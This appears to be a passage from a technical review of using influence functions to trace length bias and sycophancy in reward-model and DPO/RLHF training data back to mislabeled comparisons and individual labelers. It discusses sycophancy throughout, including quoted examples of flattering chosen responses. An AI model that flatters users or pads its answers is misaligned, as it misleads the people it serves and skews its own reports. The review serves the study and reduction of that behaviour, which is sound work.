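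For sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded how much responses in Anthropic-HH and two other preference datasets validated the user, taking into account whether the user was right. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Ratings that Min and colleagues collected for 1,071 held-out Anthropic-HH comparisons show no overall preference for sycophantic responses, with the chosen response less sycophantic in 171 cases and more sycophantic in 150.

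Sycophancy may also come from an earlier training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly training examples activate a "sycophancy" direction inside several models. Preference data activated it more strongly than supervised fine-tuning data in only one model, OLMo 3.

But even a small skew could matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes an idealized reward model with unlimited data and finds that labelers' average bias determines whether the reward favors agreement. Training a chatbot on such a reward can amplify the bias.

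### Planting biased labels

Nobody knows which of a dataset's original labels are biased, so Min and colleagues planted biased labels and tested whether influence scores could find them. They drew two samples of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, one for length bias and one for sycophancy.

For length bias, they took 20% of the comparisons and marked the longer response as the chosen one, which flipped 984 labels (6.56% of the dataset). For sycophancy, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate every response from 1 (neutral or balanced) to 5 (highly biased toward the user's opinion) and averaged the two ratings. They then flipped about 626 labels (4.17%) to favor the more sycophantic response.

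The sycophancy ratings are a noisy standard. Two researchers rated 100 examples by hand, and their agreement with the language models had a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two researchers reached only 0.40 with each other, so a large part of the noise comes from the concept itself. Min and colleagues chose the wording of the rating prompt by its agreement with people, so 0.32 may be slightly optimistic. Some of the planted labels probably favor a response that most people wouldn't call more sycophantic, and no detector could be expected to find those.

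It is also unclear how blatant the planted sycophancy was. Min and colleagues say they flipped labels where the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which would make the flips subtle. But the chosen response was less sycophantic in 16% of the validation comparisons, so unless most of those gaps were larger than 1.5 points, the rule should have flipped well over the 4.17% of training labels that were flipped. They may have applied the rule to only part of the data, or the paper may have the inequality backwards.

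They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each altered dataset and scored every training comparison with the compressed version of DataInf. The query for length was the loss on the Concise set, the 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the chosen response was shorter. For sycophancy, it was the loss on the Less Sycophantic set of 171 comparisons. If the method works, the comparisons with flipped labels should have the highest positive scores.

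### Detection results

The table reports two measures of success, AUC and average precision. AUC is the probability that a randomly picked flipped comparison scores higher than a randomly picked unflipped one. For average precision, the comparisons are sorted from highest score to lowest. The precision at each flipped comparison is the share of comparisons up to and including it that are flipped, and average precision is the mean of these values. A random ordering gives an average precision about equal to the share of flipped comparisons in the whole dataset.

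| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Random ordering | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

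Self-confidence flags labels to which the trained reward model gives a low probability, and entropy flags comparisons where the model gives both responses similar probabilities of being preferred. The other two baselines flag comparisons whose activations are far from those of the validation set. Min and colleagues gave these two an advantage by using whichever of the model's 32 layers produced the best AUC, but influence scores still did much better.

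Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the better response in each pair, and counted a disagreement with the label as a detection. At the same false alarm rate, influence scores detected more of the flipped labels. They report an advantage over GPT-4o of 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and over Gemini of 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy.

This comparison is less favorable to influence functions than it looks. The prompt was to judge which response was more helpful and honest, and it included three examples but no instruction to look for length or flattery. GPT-4o was also a poor choice of judge for sycophancy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it and two other language models as evaluators, the three preferred the more sycophantic rewrite roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't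 help. GPT-4o and the Gemini model both date from 2024, and a stronger model with a more direct prompt might close the gap.

### Reading a flagged list

Even with an AUC of 0.800, most flagged comparisons will be false alarms, because flipped labels are rare. Min and colleagues report that when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the labels flipped to plant a length bias, the detector correctly passes over 66.4% of the unflipped ones. It wrongly flags the other 33.6%, about 4,700 comparisons. Someone checking the flagged list would therefore read about 5,500 comparisons to find 787 flipped labels, or one in seven.

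For sycophancy, the detector leaves only 48.9% of the unflipped labels unflagged at the same threshold. It would flag about 7,850 comparisons, more than half the dataset, and only one in 16 of those would have a flipped label. Someone reading in random order would have to read 12,000 comparisons to find 80% of the flips, so using the scores reduces the reading by about a third for sycophancy and a little over half for length.

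The results at the top of the list are better than these averages. Three of the four highest-scoring comparisons had flipped labels in the length experiment, and one of the top four did in the sycophancy experiment.

Some of the false alarms may also be correct detections. The original labels had some bias, and a labeler who chose a long, poor response in good faith would produce a comparison that looks just like a planted one. Flagging it counts as a false alarm in the precision figures.

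A developer with real data also has to decide how far down the ranked comparisons to read. Zero is not a useful cutoff, because near a minimum of the training loss the scores add up to about zero however good the labels are. Min and colleagues didn't have this problem in their experiments because they knew how many labels they had flipped.

### Would a simpler rule do as well?

All 984 comparisons with planted length labels have a longer chosen response, so a rule that flags every comparison with a longer chosen response would catch them all without a reward model or gradients. Min and colleagues don't report how well this rule performs, but their dataset figures allow an estimate.

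The estimate depends on how many unflipped comparisons also have a longer chosen response. If the training data before flipping had the same mix as the validation set, 57% of its chosen responses were longer, and 61% of the unflipped comparisons would be false alarms. The number of flips suggests a higher figure. To make the longer response win throughout 20% of the data, Min and colleagues flipped 6.56% of all labels, or about a third of that 20%. The original labelers had therefore chosen the longer response in the other two thirds. If they did so at the same rate in the rest of the data, 72% of the unflipped comparisons would be false alarms.

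Checking which response is longer always ranks a flipped comparison above one whose chosen response is shorter, and ties it with one whose chosen response is longer. If a tie counts as half, the AUC is one minus half the false-alarm rate, or between 0.64 and 0.70. The precision is 9% to 10%. The length check beats all four baselines by AUC, though it does clearly worse than influence scores.

A better rule would combine length with the reward model's prediction error. It would rank comparisons with a longer chosen response first, starting with the labels to which the reward model gives the lowest probability, and put all others last. For this rule to reach an AUC of 0.80, the model's probabilities would have to separate flipped from unflipped labels within the first group with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.72. Self-confidence reached an AUC of 0.616 on the whole dataset. If it did the same within the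 first group, the combined rule would have an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77.

The true figure could be higher. A reward model that favors longer responses also gives low probabilities to many unflipped labels where the labeler chose the shorter response. These labels take up many of the top places in the self-confidence list, and the combined rule moves them all to the bottom.

The influence score has the same two parts, the prediction error $1-p$ and a term for how closely the comparison's gradient difference aligns with the query's. If the second term mostly reflects length, the score is close to the combined rule. That rule needs only a forward pass, so it would be an easy baseline to add. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which selects training comparisons by the gap between the implicit rewards of their two responses, includes a length baseline. Training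 on the longest 10% of pairs gave a better reward model than training on a random 10%, but a clearly worse one than the paper's own method.

For sycophancy, the corresponding rule would flag every comparison in which the language models gave the chosen response the higher rating. In the validation set, this was true of 14% of the original labels. If the training data was similar, the rule would catch all the planted labels with about 15% false alarms, for an AUC of 0.93. This is circular as a test of detection, because Min and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which labels to flip. But they also needed the ratings to build the validation set. A developer who trusts such ratings and can afford to collect them for all 15,000 comparisons may have little need for influence scores. The scores are more useful when good ratings are expensive, for example because they need an expert's time.

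### The validation set defines the bias

Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with the opposite query, the Verbose set of 3,492 held-out comparisons in which the longer response was chosen. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, close to the 0.200 that exactly reversing the original ranking would give.

A flipped length label favors the longer response and contradicts the original labeler's judgment of which response was more helpful. In both validation sets, the chosen response is the one labelers found more helpful, so flipped labels would look harmful on both sets if the scores mainly measured helpfulness. But on the Verbose set, they rank among the most beneficial comparisons in the data. Min and colleagues also conclude that the scores may respond to verbosity more than to quality. The combined rule above would produce the same reversal.

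The full validation set, which mixes the two kinds, did worse than the Concise set but still better than chance. The scores may also contain some information about quality. Another possible explanation is that the query gives more weight to comparisons the model gets wrong. In a reward model that favors length, those are mostly the concise ones, so even a mixed set would act partly like the Concise set.

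A validation set that expresses the right trait can still be a poor query if its text looks different from the training data. Min and colleagues built another concise set from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, using 145 comparisons in which the shorter response was more helpful. The AUC was 0.620, about the same as for self-confidence and lower than for simply checking which response is longer. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from a single keyword to long instructions, and a newer model wrote the responses. The training data, from Anthropic-HH, has mostly simple questions.

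The small size of the HelpSteer2 set is probably not the problem. When Min and colleagues used random subsets of their own validation sets, performance stopped improving at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy. This result is useful in practice because a developer can check that many comparisons by hand. It also makes sense, because averaging the query gradient over a few dozen comparisons is enough to bring out what they have in common.

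The same averaging also picks up unintended patterns in the hand-picked set. If the chosen responses in that set happen to be more formal as well as less sycophantic, the scores will also flag comparisons whose chosen responses are informal. Someone would have to read the flagged comparisons to discover the problem.

### The survey of unaltered labels

Planted labels can show only that the method finds the kind of error the experimenters planted. So Min and colleagues also trained reward models on the original labels and took the 100 comparisons with the highest scores for each trait, along with 100 random ones from the same data. Four annotators, two of whom had co-written the paper, picked the more helpful and honest response in each pair or declared a tie. They saw the responses in shuffled order, without the original labels. A comparison counted as mislabeled if the annotators preferred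 the response the original labeler had rejected.

| Comparisons | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, top 100 | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, top 100 | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The differences are 34 percentage points for length and 22 for sycophancy. With samples of 100, the 95% ranges are roughly 22 to 46 points and 9 to 35 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

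Some of the flagged labels are plainly bad. When one user asked how long it takes to become a US citizen, the labeler chose several paragraphs of confused speculation about green cards over a short, mostly accurate answer. In the sycophancy list, a user told the assistant that an online search had confirmed its answer about which of two banks was older. The chosen response thanked the user effusively for checking, while the rejected one was merely polite.

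The survey measured whether labels were wrong, not whether they were biased. A labeler who doesn't care about length can still choose a long, inaccurate answer, for instance by missing its errors. In most of the top 100 comparisons for length, the chosen response is presumably the longer one, since the query selects for that. The survey didn't include the natural control, which would be 100 random comparisons where the chosen response is also longer.

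The random sample puts a rough limit on the error rate that such a control could have found. Suppose that 57 of the 100 random comparisons had a longer chosen response and that all 13 mislabeled ones were among them. The error rate in that group would be 13 out of 57, or 23%, which is about half of the 47% in the flagged list. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a list of the most extreme differences in length might have a higher error rate than a random sample. Another useful control would be a list of the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability, because mislabeled comparisons tend to have high loss whatever trait the query expresses.

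For sycophancy, annotators marked a third of the labels as wrong even in the random sample. These comparisons come from a later part of Anthropic-HH, where more heavily trained models wrote the responses, so the two responses may be harder to tell apart. When annotators and labelers disagree this often on ordinary comparisons, a disagreement is weaker evidence that the labeler made a mistake.

A smaller concern is that two of the annotators were authors. The shuffling hid the labels, but someone who knew the study's purpose might guess that the wordier or more flattering response was the one under suspicion. Min and colleagues don't give separate results for the two outside annotators, which would have helped show whether this affected the annotations.

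### Reward models that score near chance

To check the scores, Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons in the altered datasets and retrained the reward models. Accuracy rose by up to 14% on the Concise set and up to 16% on the Less Sycophantic set.

Min and colleagues report accuracies for the length experiment separately for the Concise and Verbose sets, which together make up the whole validation set. Weighting the two by size gives an overall accuracy of only about 47% to 49%, which is puzzling because guessing would give 50% and always picking the longer response would give 57%. The reported accuracies are the same in the second and third preprint versions of the paper.

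If the reported accuracies are right, the reward models had learned almost nothing that helped them predict labelers' choices on new prompts. They could still have fitted their own training labels, and the detection results show that the scores carried information about which labels had changed. But a low probability for a label suggests that the label may be wrong when the model has learned what labelers find helpful; otherwise, it may only show that the label was hard to memorize. Detection could therefore work better or worse on a reward model that a developer would actually use. Alternatively, the team may have made an error in computing or reporting the accuracies.

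Relabeling made the model favor short responses more without making it better at judging them. If accuracy on the Concise set rises by 14 percentage points while overall accuracy changes by no more than two, accuracy on the Verbose set must fall by at least seven points.

Fixing one trait can also make an unrelated one worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized length while training a chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot's responses got shorter as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Accuracy on a concise validation set wouldn't reveal this kind of change.

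### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-label experiments on another dataset or with another reward model, so the evidence on these two biases comes from a single study. *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length and sycophancy, despite earlier work on these biases.

The closest later use of influence functions is *Concept Influence*, from the research organization FAR.AI. It looks for the training examples behind broad traits, such as sycophancy, that appear when a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow subject. It doesn't use comparisons, but it shows that simple probes, which measure how strongly an example activates a concept inside the model, can approximate its influence scores. The probes run more than 20 times faster and perform competitively when the training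 and test data are similar, so they would be another fast baseline for the sycophancy experiment.

A more basic difficulty is that sycophancy may come from many comparisons rather than a small set. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO on random subsets of a large preference dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO. Sycophancy grew steadily with the amount of data and took at least 75,000 comparisons to reach the level of the fully trained model. More data had no further effect, so one could discard over 70% of the dataset without affecting the trait. The paper concludes that the signal is diffuse and would be hard to remove with simple filtering.

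The experiment doesn't quite establish the point about filtering, because a random subset keeps the same mix of comparisons as the whole dataset. Removing a well-chosen 10% might still work, and influence scores are one way to choose it. But if tens of thousands of ordinary-looking comparisons each contribute a little, each will have a small score, and a developer who reads only the top 100 will miss nearly all of them.

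## Can the scores show which labeler is responsible?

When a reward model has learned a bias, the developer may want to know whether it came from many labelers or just one. A shared bias calls for new instructions or a different pool of labelers, but a conversation may be enough to correct one person's habit.

### Adding up scores by labeler

If all of one labeler's comparisons get a little extra weight together, the parameters move by the sum of the individual movements. The labeler's influence is therefore the sum of the scores for the set $L$ of comparisons they labeled:

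$$\mathcal{I}(L) = \sum_{z \in L} \mathcal{I}(z)$$

The predicted change in the query loss from removing that person's work is $-\mathcal{I}(L)/n$.

Near a minimum of the training loss, all the scores sum to about zero, so the labelers' totals do too. If every labeler had the same bias and judged similar prompts, each total would be close to zero, however biased the model was. A labeler's total therefore shows how they differ from the other labelers, not any bias they all share.

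In an extended version of the earlier example with the two-parameter reward model, 40 labelers each judge pairs A and B. The query is the same, and the longer response is the worse one in both pairs.

| Labelers | Choice on pair A | Choice on pair B | Total score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Better | Longer | −0.67 + 0.67 = 0 |
| 10 | Longer | Longer | +2.0 + 0.67 = +2.67 |
| 10 | Better | Better | −0.67 − 2.0 = −2.67 |

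The totals correctly identify the ten labelers who always chose the longer response. But the totals are zero for the 20 labelers in the first row, who supplied two-thirds of the labels that favor length on pair B.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, used this kind of sum to distinguish agreement among experts from one expert's habit. They studied a child maltreatment hotline where a single worker assessed each call. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and estimated each worker's influence on a prediction. Then they ranked the workers from most to least influential and took the average rank, weighted by influence. With ten equally influential workers, this average is 5.5. If one worker has 91% of the influence and the other nine have 1% each, it is 1.45, which suggests that the prediction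 depends on one person.

They count a prediction as a consensus if no worker has a noticeable influence on it. They warn that a consensus may reflect a shared bias as easily as shared expertise, and that it's impossible to tell which from the decisions alone.

### Why the sum is only a first-order estimate

The sum assumes that removing one comparison doesn't change the effect of removing the next. In the example with 40 labelers, the formula predicts that removing one person who always chose the longer response changes the query loss by −0.033, and refitting gives −0.034. For five such people, the prediction is −0.167 and the true change is −0.195. For all ten, the prediction is −0.333, but refitting lowers the loss by the full 0.693 because the remaining labels on pair A are unanimous, as in the earlier example.

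Koh, Ang and colleagues tested such sums on logistic regression models for five datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They removed groups of similar examples that made up between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of at least 0.89, but the predicted effect sizes were often far off. The predictions were usually too small for groups whose removal raised the test loss, but this pattern didn't hold for groups whose removal lowered it, which are the ones that matter when looking for bias. The researchers also constructed artificial cases in which the predicted effect had the wrong sign, so high correlations aren't guaranteed.

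One case study used sentences that crowdworkers had written for MultiNLI, a dataset of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs that either agree, contradict each other or are neutral. Across workers, the summed influence of a worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effect of retraining without them, depending on the genre of text. This is encouraging, but the model was a simple one that ignored word order and got only 50% of the test pairs right, so the result is weak evidence about a reward model built on a language model with billions of parameters.

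### Number of labels, prompts and chance

A labeler's total score depends on how many labels they gave as well as how they labeled. Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 50 and labelers don't differ in how they label. By chance, someone with 2,500 labels will typically have a total around 2,500 above or below zero, compared with 250 for someone with 25 labels. The most prolific labelers will therefore be at both ends of a ranking by total.

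De-Arteaga and colleagues divide each expert's sum by their number of cases. But this reverses the problem, because the labeler with fewer cases now tends to have the larger average by chance, typically 10, compared with 1 for the prolific labeler. A fairer ranking would divide each average by its standard error.

Koh and colleagues found that the number of examples a MultiNLI worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence. In another dataset, where automatic rules had labeled sentences about chemicals and diseases, rules that labeled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not.

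Labelers also see different prompts. A labeler who happens to get many pairs whose responses differ greatly in length will have larger scores on a length query than one who mostly compares responses of similar length. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of hotline workers on night or weekend shifts, who may take different kinds of calls than other workers do.

The best solution is to have several people judge the same pair. Let $g$ be the gradient difference in favor of the first response, $p$ the probability the model gives to that choice, and $c = \nabla f^\top H^{-1} g$. A label for the first response scores $(1-p)\,c$ and a label for the second scores $-p\,c$, so the two differ by $c$ whatever the model's confidence. Subtracting the average score of all labels on a pair therefore removes the advantage or disadvantage of being assigned that pair, and leaves only how the labeler's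 choice differed from the others'.

One can check whether the ranking is due to chance by shuffling the labelers' names within each pair many times and recalculating the ranking each time. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) did this 5,000 times in a study of how annotators explain their labels. Most of the 20 writing-style features it measured differed between annotators by more than shuffling could explain. The test must also correct for the number of labelers, because in a group of 227 people with no real differences, about 11 would otherwise appear significantly different at the 5% level.

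### Equal totals, different patterns

Suppose Carol and Dave have each labeled 100 comparisons, and each labeler's scores on a sycophancy query add up to +200. Each of Carol's comparisons scores +2. Four of Dave's score +98 and the other 96 score −2.

The formula predicts the same effect from removing Carol's comparisons as from removing Dave's. But Carol seems to have a slight, steady preference for flattering responses, while Dave usually labels against flattery and has four comparisons that need rechecking. Without each person's four highest-scoring comparisons, Carol's total is +192 and Dave's is −192. Dave's average score of 2 has a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance.

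Rereading Dave's four comparisons might not reveal any mistakes, since an unusual label gets a high weight even if it is right. Labelers also often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that in MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from both crowdworkers and screened experts, the two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

### The Alice and Bob experiment

Min and colleagues used influence scores to help a simulated non-expert labeler, Bob, label more like a simulated expert, Alice. The data came from HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each simulated labeler multiplies the four ratings by its own weights, adds the results, and chooses the response with the higher total.

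Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she valued correctness most and penalized verbosity. She labeled 432 validation comparisons, and Bob labeled 8,218 training comparisons. Min and colleagues tried five sets of weights for Bob, all of which rewarded verbosity. One set was 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. On average, Bob agreed with Alice 73% of the time.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Bob labels the training comparisons, and the experimenters train a reward model on his labels.
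2. They compute an influence score for each of Bob's comparisons, using the loss on Alice's validation set as the query.
3. They split the comparisons at the median score and treat the half with higher scores as mislabeled.
4. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's four ratings from the chosen response's.
5. They fit a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, to separate the two halves using these four differences. Its coefficients become Bob's new weights.

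If Bob's harmful labels tend to favor verbose responses over correct ones, the classifier will give correctness a positive weight and verbosity a negative one, as Alice does.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, the reward model's accuracy by 2.2%, and the cosine similarity between Alice's and Bob's weights by 0.45. If the 15.8% is in percentage points, agreement reached about 89%. The published weights imply an average starting similarity of about 0.36, so it ended at about 0.81. The method still worked reasonably well with only 50 of Alice's comparisons. Using k-nearest neighbors or Mahalanobis distance in place of influence scores made all three measures worse.

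The reward model improved much less than the labels did. Perhaps many of the corrected labels were close calls that were hard for a reward model to predict either way.

The median split is also too crude to use as feedback. It marks half of Bob's labels as wrong, and would do so even if he had started with Alice's exact weights. Bob disagreed with Alice on only about 27% of the training comparisons, so at least 46% of the labels marked as wrong are ones Alice would have given too. The classifier can still work because it needs only an average difference between the halves, but a person who received the list would learn some wrong lessons.

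Min and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is unrealistic in other ways. Alice and Bob use the same four ratings for every response and differ only in how they weight them. A real non-expert might miss that an answer is wrong, and new weights wouldn't fix that. Bob also adopts the new weights mechanically, whereas a person would probably look at a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring comparisons and try to figure out what to change.

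Bob might do just as well with a simpler approach, rating the responses in Alice's 432 comparisons and fitting four weights directly to her choices. The experiment excludes this option because Bob is assumed to have no ratings for Alice's set, although the algorithm uses ratings for all 8,218 of his own comparisons.

The experiment also doesn't test whether scores can identify a responsible labeler, because Bob supplied every label in the training set.

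### Datasets that identify their labelers

No published study appears to have traced a trained model's sycophancy to real, identified annotators. *From Preference Data to Personalization* probably comes closest, but it compares whole datasets and doesn't train models on them. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by a net 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The paper suggests that the two collection methods may put people in different roles, since Arena voters may pick what they personally like. Whoever designed the task may therefore bear some of the responsibility for a sycophantic dataset.

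Anthropic-HH, which Min and colleagues used to look for biased labels, doesn't record who labeled each example. The table compares it with three datasets that do. Most of the figures come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset. The number of annotators for MultiPref comes from *RE-PO* (2025).

| Dataset | Labelers | Comparisons per labeler | Identifies labelers? | Several people judge the same responses? |
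|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 115 | About 1,470 on average | No | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 | Yes | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 | Yes | At least 10 people for 2,582 prompts |
| MultiPref | 227 | About 184 on average | Yes | Four people per pair |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed participant profile. The researchers also encouraged participants to discuss their values and controversial topics, where sycophancy is likely to appear. But participants wrote their own prompts, which makes a person's habits hard to separate from the subjects they raised. PRISM is also unsuitable for studying length bias, because the researchers told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer. *Drift* (2025), a study of personalized models, describes PRISM's data as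 too sparse to build a reliable reward model for any one user.

MultiPref is probably the best dataset for tracing a bias to individuals, since four people judged each pair. There is some evidence that its annotators differ. *RE-PO* estimated each annotator's reliability while training a model with a variant of DPO, and found a reliable majority and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight. The method improved the trained model's results and could be a useful alternative to influence scores. But a single reliability value doesn't show whether a person favors flattery, length or something else.

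### The experiment that would be needed

A researcher could train a reward model on all four judgments for each MultiPref pair, then compute each judgment's influence score for a sycophancy query. People from outside the annotator pool should label the validation set. Labels from a language model could favor one group of annotators, since *Whose Gold?* found that three language models agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the majority of experts.

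The next step would be to subtract the average score for each pair, average the results by labeler, and compare the ranking with those obtained after shuffling the labelers' names. The ranking should also be similar across two random halves of each labeler's work. A simple baseline would be how often each labeler chose the more sycophantic response when the two differed in sycophancy.

The most important test is to retrain the model without the labelers who have the most harmful scores, and compare it with a model trained after removing the same number of labels at random. One labeler supplied only about 0.4% of the judgments, so randomness in training could hide the effect of removing their labels. Removing the ten highest-ranked labelers and repeating each run several times would give a better chance of detecting a change. Planting sycophantic labels under one labeler's name would be a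 useful preliminary check.

### Judging a person's work

Even if this experiment succeeded, a labeler's score would be a reason to reread some of their comparisons and ask how they understood the instructions. It wouldn't show that they had been careless or dishonest. The same person can also score well on one query and badly on another. Koh and colleagues found that MultiNLI workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others.

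Paying people according to their scores would be harder to justify. *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence Functions* (2019) proposes paying contributors in proportion to how much their data lowers a model's loss. With preference labels, this would reward people for agreeing with whoever labeled the validation set. It would pay less to a labeler who carefully reported a minority view, and give the others a reason to guess what the validation set favors.

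## What have the scores shown about models trained with DPO and RLHF?

Li and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply influence functions to preference training, scoring each stage of RLHF separately.

They fine-tuned Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on the chosen responses from about 100,000 Anthropic-HH comparisons. They then trained one copy of each model with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for RLHF's reinforcement learning stage. The table gives the average change in five traits from before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to after DPO or PPO.

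| Trait | Test | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxicity of the worst of five continuations of a sentence | Negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | How often the model agrees with stereotypes | Up 150% |
| Machine ethics | How often the model fails to recognize a wrong action | Down 31% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Down 25% |
| Privacy | How often the model reveals details that users asked it to protect | Up 12% |

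As with bias, most of the loss of truthfulness came from SFT, whereas privacy leaks increased mainly during PPO and DPO.

### What the contribution scores measure

Li and colleagues used DataInf with each stage's loss to look for the responsible data. For DPO, their query treats the model's response after the stage as chosen and its response before the stage as rejected. A comparison therefore gets a high contribution if giving it more weight would push the model further in the direction it moved during DPO.

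The two responses can differ in many ways besides the trait. In the bias test, the model answers yes or no and then explains its answer in up to 70 tokens. If DPO also made the explanations more polite, comparisons that teach politeness will get high contributions too. A query that used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would isolate the bias better.

Li and colleagues average the contributions over the whole dataset and report that the averages agree with the measured changes in the five traits, which they take as support for the method. But near a minimum of the training loss, all scores sum to about zero, including DataInf's, because those are linear in each comparison's gradient. An average well above zero mainly shows that training stopped early and that the remaining gradient still points roughly in the direction the model was moving. Many unfinished training runs would produce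 such an average, whatever data they used.

The averages are also hard to compare between models and traits, because Li and colleagues divide every score by the largest one before averaging. A small average doesn't necessarily mean that a few examples caused most of the change, although they say it typically does. If 99,999 comparisons each have a raw contribution of 1 and one comparison has 50, the average after the division is 0.02, even though the outlier supplies only 0.05% of the total.

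The scores mostly matched intuition for individual comparisons that were picked because they looked harmful to a human reader. No control group of harmless-looking comparisons was scored, and the models weren't retrained without the high-scoring comparisons.

### Converting full fine-tuning to LoRA form

DataInf suits LoRA better than full fine-tuning, but Li and colleagues had trained all the weights, so they converted the models to LoRA form. For each layer, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and used singular value decomposition to approximate the difference by a product $BA$ of two thin matrices with rank 4. They then computed gradients for $A$ and $B$ only. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of weights that need gradients from 16.8 million to 32,768.

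If $G$ is a comparison's gradient for the layer's full weight matrix, its gradients for the two thin matrices are $GA^\top$ and $B^\top G$. The conversion drops any part of $G$ that lies outside both the four input directions in $A$ and the four output directions in $B$. Training as a whole changed the layer most in those directions, so the conversion probably favors effects that many comparisons share. A few unusual comparisons that taught the model something specific could get scores near zero. The paper doesn't report how much of the total weight change the rank-4 approximation keeps.

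The converted form also gives a counterexample to Li and colleagues' claim that the losses are convex. Suppose the margin is $ab$, where $a$ is one entry of $A$ and $b$ is one entry of $B$. The margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31 at both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$, but the loss is 0.69 at their midpoint, $a=b=0$. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Ordinary neural networks have the same problem because their layers multiply each other's outputs.

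### From the reward model to the chatbot

For PPO, Li and colleagues computed influence scores for the reward model instead of the chatbot. They used one public reward model for all four chatbots. It had 6 billion parameters and ranked 69% of held-out comparisons correctly. The query was its loss on pairs of chatbot responses, one from after PPO and one from before. The scores therefore estimate how each training comparison affects the reward, but not how the reward affects the chatbot.

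In an idealized case, the missing step has a simple form. Rafailov and colleagues' solution to the reinforcement learning problem makes the chatbot's probability for each response proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If a comparison gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, differentiating the log of this probability gives

$$\frac{d \log \pi(y \mid x)}{d\epsilon} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{d r(x,y)}{d\epsilon} - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\,\frac{d r(x,y')}{d\epsilon}\right]$$

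The second term is the average change in reward over everything the chatbot might say to that prompt. Suppose giving a comparison more weight raises the reward for a flattering response by 0.02 and the average reward by 0.03. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Li and colleagues' PPO runs, the flattering response's log-probability falls by 0.2, which makes it 18% less likely. An influence score for that response's reward would therefore have the wrong sign as an estimate of the change in its probability.

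The average cancels when the query compares two responses to the same prompt, as theirs does. In the ideal case, the reward model then ranks the training comparisons correctly. But real PPO runs stop before reaching the ideal solution and learn only from responses the chatbot generates during training. If the chatbot never produces a flattering response, a higher reward for flattery is unlikely to change its behavior.

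Other researchers have computed influence scores during PPO training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, scored training examples within a single round of PPO, and Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, used similar scores to discard unhelpful responses while training models to reason. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tracked an example's effect through later rounds, including on what the model generates next. In all three studies the training examples are the model's own attempts at a task, so the scores don't measure the influence of the human comparisons used to train a reward model.

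### Why the most aligned comparisons trained worse

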